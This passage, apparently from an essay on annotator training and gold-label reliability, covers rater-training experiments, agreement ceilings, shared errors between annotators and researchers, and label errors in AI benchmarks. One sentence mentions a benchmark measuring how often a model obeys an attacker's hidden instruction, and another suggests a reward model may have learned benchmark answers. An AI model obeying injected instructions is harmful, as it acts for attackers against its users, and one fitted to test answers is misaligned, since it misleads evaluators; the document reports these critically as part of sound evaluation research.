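| After the course | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 1.25 |

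The supervisor's average falls from 5.5 to 4, the middle of the scale, and each employee now gets two different scores, so leniency and halo both appear to have fallen. But the scores are five times as far from the truth as before, because the supervisor has learned what ratings are supposed to look like without learning how to recognize good work.

Bernardin and Pence doubted that high scores are necessarily an error, since employers try to hire good people and weak employees tend to leave. The psychologist William Cooper made a similar point about halo in 1981. Someone who plans well may really be better at other parts of the job, in which case a rater who separates the scores removes true information.

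Error training does not always make ratings worse. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983), a randomised experiment with 108 people, found that error training reduced halo but left leniency and accuracy unchanged. Training aimed directly at accuracy improved it, and worked better alone than combined with error training.

Developers could make the same mistake when they warn annotators about length. Suppose the longer of two summaries is better in 60 of every 100 comparisons, but annotators choose it in 70. A warning might reduce that to 50. Annotators would no longer appear to favor length, but they would now choose the shorter summary too often and still be wrong in at least ten comparisons. So the instruction that removed the effect of length in OpenAI's book-summarization project may not have made the ratings more accurate.

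### Frame-of-reference training

In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed teaching raters a shared standard for good and bad work instead of a list of errors. A typical course in this frame-of-reference training has four steps:

1. The trainer and trainees discuss what the job requires and define the qualities, or dimensions, that they will rate.
2. The trainer gives examples of effective, average and ineffective behaviour on each dimension.
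3. Trainees practise on recorded or written cases. In the original proposal, they rated one outstanding, one average and one unsatisfactory employee and justified every score.
4. The trainer reveals the correct scores and the reasons for them, and the group discusses where its own scores differed.

Practice and feedback seem to be the most important steps. Bernardin and Pence had already tried a 45-minute course with definitions and examples but no practice or feedback. Its trainees rated more accurately than people given error training, but no more accurately than people given no training. In a 1984 experiment, McIntyre, Smith and Hassett gave trainees a 30-minute course that included just one practice video with feedback, and they rated more accurately than both an error-training group and a control group.

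That comparison was not entirely fair, because only the frame-of-reference group got practice and feedback. Stamoulis points out that several studies had this problem, and that the frame-of-reference course was also longer in some of them. So the benefit might have come from practice of any kind.

McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, separated the parts of the training and used a more rigorous control group. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the benefit. The rest of the content made raters agree with one another more but did not further improve their accuracy. A developer who tracked only agreement between annotators could therefore wrongly conclude that lectures and definitions had improved accuracy.

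### Four kinds of accuracy

"Accuracy" can mean several things in these experiments. A supervisor who ranks everyone correctly but scores them all a point too high is wrong about every score and right about who is best. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed how to separate such errors. Cronbach was studying how well people predict others' answers to questionnaires, but the same mathematics applies to ratings of employees:

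average squared error = E² + DE² + SA² + DA²

Each term is an error, so smaller is better:

- E, elevation, is the error in the rater's overall average.
- DE, differential elevation, covers errors in how far each employee is above or below the group's average.
- SA, stereotype accuracy, covers errors in how strong or weak the whole group is on each dimension.
- DA, differential accuracy, covers errors in each employee's particular strengths and weaknesses, after removing the other three.

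Suppose Asha's true scores are 5 for planning and 3 for communication, while Ben's are both 2. A generous rater adds a point to every score, and a cautious rater scores everything 3.

| | Generous rater | Cautious rater |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 1 | 0 |
| Differential elevation | 0 | 1 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0 | 0.25 |
| Differential accuracy | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average squared error | 1 | 1.5 |

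The generous rater's scores correctly show which of the two to promote, but they would mislead an employer who wants to know whether Ben meets a minimum standard of 3. The cautious rater's scores give exactly the right average for the group but don't help the employer choose between the two.

Elevation, like an essay grader's severity, cancels out when one annotator compares two outputs, but it affects the scores that people or AI graders give to single outputs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that human and AI graders often rank the measures of a voice assistant's performance in the same order but give scores that differ in absolute level. Its remedy is to adjust the AI scores to a human baseline, which works only where the human scores are reproducible.

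Cronbach also worked out how widely a rater should spread scores. The error is smallest when the spread equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation between the rater's scores and the true ones. Take a true spread (standard deviation) of 1, a correlation of 0.4 and a correct average. A rater who spreads scores with a standard deviation of s then has an average squared error of:

s² + 1 − 2 × 0.4 × s

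The error is 0.84 at the best spread of 0.4, but 1.2 at the true spread of 1. Giving everyone the same score gives an error of 1, so a rater with some insight can do worse than one who makes no distinctions. Error training may lower accuracy partly by encouraging raters to make sharper distinctions than they can reliably see. Similarly, annotators who record how strongly they prefer an output should stay near the middle of the scale when they can barely tell which is better.

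### What the meta-analyses found

In *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), Woehr and Huffcutt combined the early experiments to compare error training, frame-of-reference training, training in the dimensions alone and training in observing behaviour. They looked at halo, leniency and the accuracy of both ratings and observations. Roch, Woehr and colleagues updated the analysis in *Rater training revisited* (2012) with more than four times as many studies and again found frame-of-reference training effective.

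The benefit of training depended on the measure of accuracy. Roch and colleagues found the largest improvements in behavioural accuracy, which concerns what raters noticed and remembered, and in a measure that Borman introduced in 1977. Borman's measure correlates a rater's scores for several employees with their true scores, one dimension at a time. It ignores whether the scores are too high overall, so a rater who scored every employee too high by the same amount would still have a perfect correlation. In 1988 Sulsky and Balzer objected that such a measure does not assess accuracy, because it ignores how far the scores are from the true scores.

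This objection matters less for preference data, where annotators only have to put two outputs in the right order. The large improvement on Borman's measure is therefore encouraging for developers who train annotators with feedback, although the measure is a correlation across several employees rather than a choice between two outputs.

Stamoulis tested the training with Cronbach's measures and found that it improved all of them except elevation. Stamoulis also tested Bernardin and Buckley's suggestion that employers should identify raters with unusual standards and focus training on them, because the others already know the standard. Stamoulis found no sign that training improved the accuracy of unusual raters more than that of typical ones.

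Another experiment, by Lorge and Diamond, suggests the opposite. Judges estimated what proportion of people would pass each item in an ability test. The researchers then told them the difficulty of a few items. Cronbach reports that the average correlation between estimated and actual difficulty rose from 0.56 to 0.73 for the worst judges, but only from 0.73 to 0.77 for the best. Some of the worst judges had probably been unlucky the first time and would have improved anyway. Developers who retrain only the annotators with the lowest agreement can expect some improvement for the same reason, and could measure it by leaving some of those annotators untrained at first.

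### Whether experts' scores are true

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know how well someone really performed. They usually ask experts to rate the same recordings, and call the experts' average or consensus the "true score". Sulsky and Balzer criticized this practice too, because researchers define true scores in different ways, the experts may disagree, and the procedure may not capture what "true" is supposed to mean. If a true score is only an expert opinion, greater measured accuracy means greater agreement with the experts.

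Frame-of-reference experiments are especially open to this criticism, because the trainer teaches the standard that researchers later use to grade the trainees. Suppose the experts think a manager should confront a late employee at once, while an untrained rater thinks the manager should first ask why the employee was late. The rater gets a lower accuracy score even if asking first works better in practice. Trainees who have heard the experts' view can score higher without knowing more about management.

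One reply is that experts agree too closely for their scores to be a matter of taste. In Borman's *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), 14 experts rated the recordings that 146 students would later judge. Agreement among the experts reached a median of 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Borman took as indirect evidence that their average was valid. However, an average of many people is much more stable than one person's score. If the 0.97 describes the average of all 14, the standard formula for such averages gives the reliability of a single expert as:

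0.97 / (14 − 13 × 0.97) = 0.70

A single researcher's gold labels would lack the stability of a 14-person panel, and even a panel can share a mistake.

Borman's use of scripts is a better defence of the true scores. The actors acted out planned levels of performance on each dimension, so the correct order had a basis before any expert saw the tape. The scores still depend partly on opinion, because the scriptwriter had to decide what good performance looks like. But if experts who have not seen the script give ratings that match the intended levels, two separate sources support the true scores.

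Bernardin and Buckley wanted raters to learn the organization's own standard, derived from the ratings of its workers and supervisors. If an employer wants to reward the behaviour it has asked for, agreement with that standard is the purpose of the training. This argument works as long as people describe the result as agreement with the employer. Showing that the behaviour leads to more sales or happier customers would take separate evidence.

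### Calibration sessions for people who judge AI outputs

The feedback that OpenAI gave its summarization annotators in 2020 closely resembled frame-of-reference training. The qualities listed in the annotators' instructions corresponded to the dimensions of a job, and the researchers' choices corresponded to the true scores. The appraisal experiments make it more plausible that this feedback changed annotators' judgments, because random assignment separates the effect of training from the effect of selection. But most of the trainees in those experiments were students who rated a few recordings of one or two jobs, while annotators may work for months on very different prompts.

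Researchers who study AI outputs now hold similar sessions. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators coded language models' responses for 20 attributes, attended a workshop to resolve disagreements, and then coded again. Three experts supplied the gold standard. For the six annotators the researchers kept, average agreement with the experts rose by 4.6 percentage points to 78.8%, with individual gains of 0.8 to 7.8 points.

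Each annotator made roughly 460 judgments per round, so the smallest gain could easily be chance, though the average gain probably isn't. Its cause is less clear, because the annotators appear to have coded the same responses twice and may have remembered answers from the workshop or improved through practice. A stronger test would use new responses in the second round and have some annotators attend the workshop only after that round.

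Other teams calibrate annotators against one another rather than against expert answers. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three annotators separately scored five conversations with voice assistants on eight dimensions. They then met with a moderator to discuss their disagreements and agree on how to interpret the scoring guide. After that, they rated 209 sessions on their own. The annotators received no feedback against a standard, which frame-of-reference training provides. Such a meeting can clarify an unclear phrase, but the annotators can also agree on a reading that the researchers did not intend. The team took only informal notes of these agreements, which would make it hard to train a fourth annotator in the same way.

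*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisors, checked whether people who had not helped to develop its annotation guidelines could apply them. Two annotators first labelled pilot sets independently, and the team used their disagreements to refine the guidelines until agreement was stable. Two newcomers then used the finished guidelines to label 30 conversations, and reached an agreement of 0.90 for logic and 0.78 for realism. The sample is small, but it suggests that newcomers could learn much of the standard from the written guidelines. The team also refined an AI judge's instructions on 300 conversations and reported its agreement with the human labels on the same 300, which probably overstates how well it would do on new ones.

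*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, recommends finding most of the gaps in the guidelines before experts spend time on a calibration round. This advice comes from practice, not a trial. Following it would also make calibration more informative, because once the guidelines settle the obvious ambiguities, the remaining disagreements are more likely to reflect differences in the experts' judgments.

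## How reliable researcher gold labels are

Borman averaged the ratings of 14 experts to get a stable standard. A researcher gold label may be one person's choice, so a developer needs to know how often that person is right. The developer can estimate this roughly from OpenAI's 2020 summarization figures.

### The ceiling on agreement

OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. Suppose each of them independently matches a standard they share with probability q. The two-rater formula then gives:

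q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, so q = 0.84

An annotator who always matched this standard would agree with a single researcher only 84% of the time, because the researcher would be wrong on the other 16% of comparisons. Nobody whose errors are independent of the researcher's can expect to score higher. People often mistake the 73% for the limit, and Richie and colleagues found this error in well-known papers, university lectures and textbook slides.

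The annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time. With p for an annotator's accuracy:

0.84p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.77, so p = 0.90

The data are too imprecise to show that the annotators judged summaries better than the researchers who had trained them, although this result implies it if taken literally. Stiennon and colleagues give margins of one standard error, so the true rate of agreement between researchers could easily be more than four points from 73%. The table shows the results for rates up to two standard errors from 73%, with agreement between annotators and researchers held at 77%.

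| Researchers agree with each other | Researcher right | Annotator right |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 99% |
| 69% | 81% | 94% |
| 73% | 84% | 90% |
| 77% | 87% | 87% |
| 81% | 89% | 84% |

If the researchers' true rate was 77%, they and the annotators were equally accurate.

Another figure from the project suggests that the 90% is too high. If annotators were independently right 90% of the time, they would agree with one another on about 82% of comparisons. They agreed on only 72% of the training comparisons, which implies an accuracy of about 83%. Those comparisons may have been harder, or annotators and researchers may have made some of the same mistakes.

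### Mistakes that annotators and researchers share

Shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy. On a two-way choice:

agreement = 1 − annotator's error rate − researcher's error rate + 2 × share of items both get wrong

Suppose an annotator and a researcher are each wrong on 20 of the same 100 comparisons. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68. If feedback then teaches the annotator the researcher's habits, so that 12 of their errors fall on the same comparisons, they agree on 84, even though the annotator is still wrong on 20.

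OpenAI's onboarding could have had this effect, because annotators saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. If the researchers were wrong on 16% of those comparisons, then in those cases they were explaining why the worse summary was better.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example where the older test detects half of all cases and the new one detects 80%. The new test correctly appears to detect 80% if the two tests miss cases independently, but 96% if they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, independent errors in the reference commonly make a method look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better than it is.

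*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* proves that agreement with a reference is a lower limit on accuracy if, when the reference is wrong, the person or model being tested is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. The annotator who repeats 12 of the researcher's 20 mistakes breaks this condition, which is why their agreement (84%) can be higher than their accuracy (80%).

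Developers should therefore be suspicious of a score above the ceiling. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats a model that beats its calculated limit as a sign of a miscalculated limit, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, rather than superhuman performance. The researchers also calculate the limit from half the annotators and test on the other half, so that they don't fit the limit to the noise in the labels they use for scoring. If an annotator agrees with one researcher well over 84% of the time, a developer could check whether the annotator agrees with other researchers as often.

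Majority voting provides a partial test of independence. On OpenAI's training comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers as often as with one another, so both groups would be right about 83% of the time. For a majority of three annotators, the model predicts:

majority right: 0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 = 0.92

majority agrees with a researcher: 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 0.78

The observed 77% is close to this, but other models fit as well. For example, if an eighth of the comparisons were obvious to everyone and people were right on 80% of the rest, the prediction would be 77%.

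The test also can't detect mistakes that everyone shares. Suppose the common standard is wrong on one comparison in ten, perhaps because both groups overrate long summaries. Every agreement rate, including the predicted 78%, would stay the same, but each person's true accuracy would fall from 83% to 77%.

### What discussion does to gold labels

OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons with each other. They may have corrected each other's errors, or one may have given way to the other. Two researchers who are each right 84% of the time will at first disagree on 27 comparisons in 100. Suppose discussion settles all but five of these, so that they agree on 95% of comparisons. If the one who is right always persuades the other, both end up right about 95% of the time. If the more senior one always wins, both are still right only 84% of the time.

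*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise in agreement. Two authors independently judged whether 222 texts were consistent with their sources. They agreed on 75.7% at first and 93.2% after discussion, settling about 39 of 54 disagreements. Many of these changes were probably real corrections, since someone who has overlooked a sentence in the source can be shown it. It is harder to prove that one of two accurate summaries is better.

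Judgments of new items test whether discussion has given evaluators a common standard better than repeat judgments of old items do. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators of medical summaries discussed documents they had disagreed on, then independently judged 15 others. Their agreement on the new documents was significantly higher than on the full set of 75. The discussion evidently gave them a common way of judging, though not necessarily a better one.

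Researchers can also measure accuracy when the right answers are known. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), language models discussed their labels over several rounds, and both accuracy and agreement rose on all five datasets. This supports the more favourable reading, at least for AI annotators and questions with known answers.

Other people's arguments can also mislead. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical experts check passages from chatbot answers, first on their own and then with comments from earlier reviewers. Some experts who had found no error reported one after reading the comments. Cecil and Freedman wanted the comments to inform the experts, but they warn that a compelling comment may be wrong.

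The table compares kinds of gold label, assuming that each researcher is independently right 84% of the time. The perfect annotator's score equals the accuracy of the gold labels.

| Source of gold label | Perfect annotator scores | Annotator who is right 80% of the time scores |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 84% | 70% |
| Two researchers after discussion | 84–95% | 70–77% |
| Majority of three | 93% | 76% |
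| Majority of five | 97% | 78% |

Majority labels also make it easier to tell annotators apart. The gap between these two annotators is 14 points with one researcher's labels and 19 with the majority labels of five. This advantage disappears if researchers are guessing on hard comparisons.

Voting and discussion can give nearly identical results. For *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020), researchers settled pathologists' disagreements about which cells were dividing once by a third pathologist's vote and once by discussion. The total counts differed by 0.22%, and models trained on the two versions of the labels were equally accurate. The methods may diverge more for preferences, because annotators have no physical evidence against which to check a persuasive colleague's argument.

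If researchers vote on a label before they discuss it, the vote shows how divided they were, and the discussion produces reasons that can go into the annotators' instructions. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends publishing the individual labels along with the final ones.

### Keeping only the items on which everyone agrees

Some teams avoid disputed gold labels by dropping the items in dispute. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested whether an AI assistant knows when to ignore a user's stored preferences, such as a taste for jokes when it writes to a tax official. They began with 49 situations and kept 39. One they dropped was negotiating with an ex-partner, where the right tone depends on the relationship. Three authors then independently labelled each preference as appropriate or not. They were unanimous on 94.3% and discarded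 the rest.

This makes the failures easy to interpret, since few people would think emojis belong in a letter to a financial adviser. The benchmark was still hard for models, and GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have ignored. But the benchmark can't measure how a model handles cases where reasonable people disagree. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that it may not fully capture informal or socially nuanced situations.

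An annotator test built this way would overstate how well annotators do on ordinary work. Suppose everyone agrees on the easy 46% of comparisons and guesses on the rest, which gives 73% agreement overall. Three researchers will be unanimous on all the easy comparisons and, by chance, on a quarter of the hard ones. Easy comparisons then make up 77% of the test, and an annotator who scores 73% on ordinary work will score about 89% on it. Such a test could produce a drop like the one BeaverTails reported between its entry test and its first batches.

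Requiring experts to be unanimous can also remove a lot of data. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), experts were unanimous on only about half of the clips.

Even unanimous labels may be wrong. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the first annotators agreed on 1,339 passages and marked only six of them as containing an error. Measured against those labels, GPT-5 was right about 2% of the time when it reported an error. After medical experts reviewed the disputed passages, including those that only GPT-5 had flagged, that figure rose to 90%. The review favoured GPT-5 because the model had helped to choose what the experts saw. The experts weren't a reliable standard either. When two of them judged the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, which was little better than chance because they marked most passages as errors. Still, the first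 annotators clearly missed many mistakes, most of which none of them caught.

Keeping only difficult items has the opposite drawback of concentrating labeling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks that keep only the images AI models get wrong. A model is also marked wrong when the official label is wrong, so the share of bad labels grows as fewer images survive the screen. A developer who selects hard gold comparisons by keeping those that good annotators fail will also collect comparisons the researchers mislabeled.

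### Expert labels and a more varied group

Adding more researchers won't reveal a view that they all share but other people don't. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared experts with a larger group on 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In-house safety experts, who also write guidelines for raters, supplied the gold labels. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five verified the label. Separately, 104 people in the United States, recruited for a balance of age and ethnic groups, rated every conversation.

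The gold label differed from the majority view on 34% of the conversations. On 30%, only the experts considered the conversation unsafe, and on 4%, only the majority did. Random error probably doesn't explain this imbalance, because it largely cancels out among 104 people. The experts apparently had a lower threshold for calling something unsafe.

Part of the gap arises because Aroyo and colleagues combined the ratings by majority vote. If 45 of the 104 raters considered a conversation unsafe, its label was still "safe", although a company might want to know that so many objected. A lower threshold for "unsafe" would have brought the group's labels closer to the experts' on such cases.

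An annotator who always agreed with the majority would score 66% against the experts' labels and fail a test with a 75% pass mark. The score wouldn't show whether the annotator had missed something dangerous or reasonably disagreed with the experts about what counts as unsafe. The five experts' verification doesn't show which it was either, because they were checking a colleague's label and probably used the same guidelines.

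### Errors in published gold labels

Published benchmarks show what kinds of gold label go wrong most often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave 114 AI models about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, four of which test how well models judge preferences. Item response theory is the family of statistical methods to which the Rasch model for essay grading belongs. Land and Bikel estimated this curve for each item:

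P(model gives the official answer) = c + (d − c) × σ( a(θ − b) )

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The curve runs from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item's curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fitted better. In that case, stronger models were less likely to choose the official answer.

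They flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they could analyse. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. In total, roughly 1,250 items, or 6 to 7%, are doubtful. One of them is about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer labelled as better says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

The share of flagged items depended heavily on how the benchmark's makers had chosen the right answers.

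| Part of benchmark | How the makers chose the right answer | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | A concise answer must beat a detailed one with planted errors; people checked the pairs | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program checks whether the answer meets a formal constraint | 21% |
| RewardBench, chat | Existing human preferences, filtered by hand | 13% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Two AI graders agree | 10% |
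| MATH, multiple choice | Known final answer | under 1% |

Mechanical rules did worse than human preferences, because an answer can meet a formal constraint and still be less useful. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) found similar defects in benchmarks of AI misbehaviour. One benchmark is meant to count how often a model obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in its input, but it counts only the cases where the model also solves the attacker's task correctly.

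Land and Bikel's error rates are approximate because GPT-5.4 classified items as mislabelled using other strong models' judgments. Strong models can all give the same plausible wrong answer, so Land and Bikel recommend that people review the flagged items before changing any labels.

Models can also learn errors in gold labels. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the flagged labels on preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmarks' answers during training, or its developers may have tuned it to do well on them. An annotator who keeps matching gold labels that turn out to be wrong may likewise have learned the expected answers.

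Correcting labels can change which model looks best. Nahum and colleagues took 160 items from each of four datasets and found errors in 6% to 21% of the published labels. After the corrections, DeBERTa-v3, which they had trained on the datasets' own labels, fell from second to eighth of nine models, and GPT-4 rose from third to first. The procedure favoured GPT-4 because the authors rechecked only labels that a group of AI models including GPT-4 had disputed, so every correction moved a label towards that group's answer.

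Errors can also become more common when researchers build new benchmarks from old ones. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that test sets derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, have 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's error rate.

### More researchers, published agreement and appeals

The easiest way to improve gold labels is to have more than one researcher judge each comparison. Two researchers can judge it first, with a third judging only if they disagree. This gives the same label as a majority vote of three, but at 73% agreement it takes an average of 2.27 judgments per comparison instead of three. That makes a few hundred gold comparisons practical, although labeling a whole training set this way would take a lot of researcher time.

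Developers should also publish how often the researchers agreed before any discussion. Without that number, nobody can calculate the ceiling, which is why Anthropic's 63% is hard to interpret. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, is a good example because it reports agreement on the raw labels, before an AI-assisted review that could have changed them. It also gives two accuracy figures, one for the 477 items with a clear majority and a lower one that counts the 23 ties as errors.

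Annotators need a way to challenge gold labels. If a single researcher is right 84% of the time and an annotator 80%, the researcher is wrong in 43% of their disagreements. If the gold label is instead the majority vote of three such researchers, it is wrong in 23% of disagreements with the annotator, which is still often enough to make appeals worthwhile. OpenAI's annotation website had space for annotators to explain their decisions or raise concerns about a question. An appeal has an effect only if a researcher can change the gold label, restore the annotator's score and notify other annotators who were given the wrong feedback.

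Some gold-label errors will be found without an appeal. If three annotators who are each right 80% of the time independently contradict one researcher, the gold label is wrong in about 92% of cases. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset about when speakers on Tamil phone calls have finished their turn, one listener supplied 197 reference labels. All seven of the project's labellers disagreed with three of these labels, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right. The team keeps the corrected labels in one file and recalculates all later results from it.

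Such a contradiction should lead to a review, not an automatic change. OpenAI's 2019 annotators might well have contradicted a sound gold label together, because so many of them favoured copied text. The reviewer should judge the comparison before reading the annotators' reasons, so that a persuasive argument doesn't sway the judgment. Appeals also never expose a mistake that annotators and researchers share, because nobody has a reason to appeal. The review should therefore include a random sample of comparisons on which everyone agreed, judged by someone who had no part in writing the instructions.

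## Annotators who know more than the researchers

An annotator can appeal against a wrong gold label, but the appeal succeeds only if the researcher recognizes the mistake. That is less likely when the annotator is a specialist and the researcher is not. Suppose a user who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks how to cook with less salt. One answer recommends a salt substitute made of potassium chloride and explains how to use it. The other suggests lemon and herbs, and advises asking a doctor before buying a salt substitute. A researcher might choose the first answer because it is more specific. Lisinopril can raise potassium levels, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a physician would choose the second answer and lose a point in an agreement test.

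With enough such comparisons, the test can screen out the better judge. Suppose a physician picks the better medical answer 95% of the time and a researcher 70%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 68% of comparisons. A lay annotator is also right 70% of the time, but tends to be misled by the same plausible answers as the researcher. If each makes 30 errors per 100 comparisons, and 20 of those are on the same comparisons, they agree on 80%. With a pass mark of 75%, the developer would hire the lay annotator and reject the physician.

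If several specialists judge the same comparisons, the developer can check whether they contradict the gold labels in the same places. If two specialists each depart from the labels on 30% of comparisons and their mistakes are independent, they would differ from each other on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of comparisons. If they differ on only 15%, they must both contradict the labels on about 22% of comparisons, compared with the 9% expected by chance.

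*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) applies this test to ten experts who voted on pairs of structures, with an automated score as the gold label. Experts may also err together on comparisons that are hard for everyone, so the researchers grouped comparisons by the gap between the two structures' scores, as a measure of difficulty. Even then, 44 of the 45 pairs of experts disagreed less than independent errors would predict, by about eight percentage points on average. The experts apparently shared a criterion that the score lacked. The test can't show that their criterion was right, since people with the same training may share a prejudice.

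### Physicians as the standard in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses physicians' judgment instead of researchers' to assess medical answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, who wrote grading criteria for 5,000 health conversations. To test the grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 "consensus criteria" that recur across conversations. It published 60,896 of these judgments, by 186 of the physicians.

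*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so two physicians agreed about 78% of the time. They judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, and two people guessing "met" at that rate would agree on 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is about 0.36. HealthBench's developers reported a lower range of 55% to 75%, apparently because their measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.

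Stricter screening of the physicians would probably not have helped much. Differences in how lenient they were accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. However, the others may not have been equally skilled, because a physician who is often wrong, but too strict as often as too lenient, would not stand out in this analysis.

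The clearest cause of disagreement was missing information. In a separate process, physicians had labelled each prompt by the kind of uncertainty it involved.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only medical questions that are genuinely unsettled | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often about unsettled medicine than about clear cases, perhaps because they agreed on how an answer should handle the uncertainty. Adding the patient's age and medication to the prompt may therefore improve agreement on medical comparisons more than retraining the physicians would. The improvement may be modest, since these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

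Physician consensus has limits even when agreement is high. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without linking them formally to medical evidence, and proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead. Guidelines also differ between countries. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test localized to Chinese clinical practice, physicians curated 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases. An answer must meet a minimum number of these criteria, calibrated with physicians, to get any credit. A doctor trained in another country might fail an agreement test on these cases while giving advice that would be correct there.

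HealthBench has become less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a medical index, excluded it because the scores of eight current models were too close together. The index instead includes HealthBench Professional, a successor with 525 cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors wrote the successor's conversations and that physicians scored answers at several levels. Doctors with unlimited time and web access also wrote answers, which scored 43.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

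The score alone doesn't show whether the model's answers were better or only covered more of the listed points than a doctor would think worth writing down. Either way, doctors working alone met less than half of other doctors' criteria, so one doctor's answer would be a poor gold standard for another's.

### Professionals who compare finished work

OpenAI also used experts as judges outside medicine. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal memos, engineering designs and sales forecasts. Experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants to contribute tasks.

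These checks select for professional standing, but the researchers also relied on their own judgment. At first they read every task themselves and promoted the experts who consistently wrote good tasks to reviewers. After that, each task went to a generalist, who checked that it met the project's requirements, and to someone from the occupation, who checked that it was realistic. A third reviewer then worked with the expert who wrote it until the task was good enough.

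To grade the models, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, then calculate:

agreement = 1 − |first expert's score − second expert's score|

Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time by this measure, which gives half credit when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Experts who guessed and never called a tie would score 50%, and those who guessed evenly among all three options would score 56%. Corrected for chance, their agreement is roughly 0.34 to 0.42, slightly below the 0.45 among InstructGPT's annotators. The experts may be just as good at judging, because they compared spreadsheets, slides and reports that took professionals hours to produce, and two competent lawyers may value different things in a memo.

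Other experts later reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, and in about 23% of these ratings they considered the model's work better. Experts also agreed less about the work of stronger models, so this kind of grading gets harder as models improve. It already took about a year of full-time work per model, because each model required 1,980 comparisons (nine on each of 220 tasks) and each comparison took more than an hour.

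An AI grader costs less, but its agreement with experts is easy to misread. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), the model Sonnet 5 agreed with an expert at a kappa of 0.59, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.48. The paper attributes this partly to disagreement between the experts and doesn't conclude that the model was a better judge. A consistent grader, like a reward model, can match each member of a noisy panel more often than the members match each other.

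### How often experts' answers fail review

Specialists can also give wrong answers to questions that have a correct one. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 difficult questions, mostly from academic fields, that experts wrote to test leading AI models. Its organizers kept only questions that models had got wrong, which also favours questions whose official answer is wrong. Reviewers checked the questions, but according to the instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a review should take about three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify an answer if solving the question would take more than five minutes.

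Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole set more thoroughly:

| Result of the review | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
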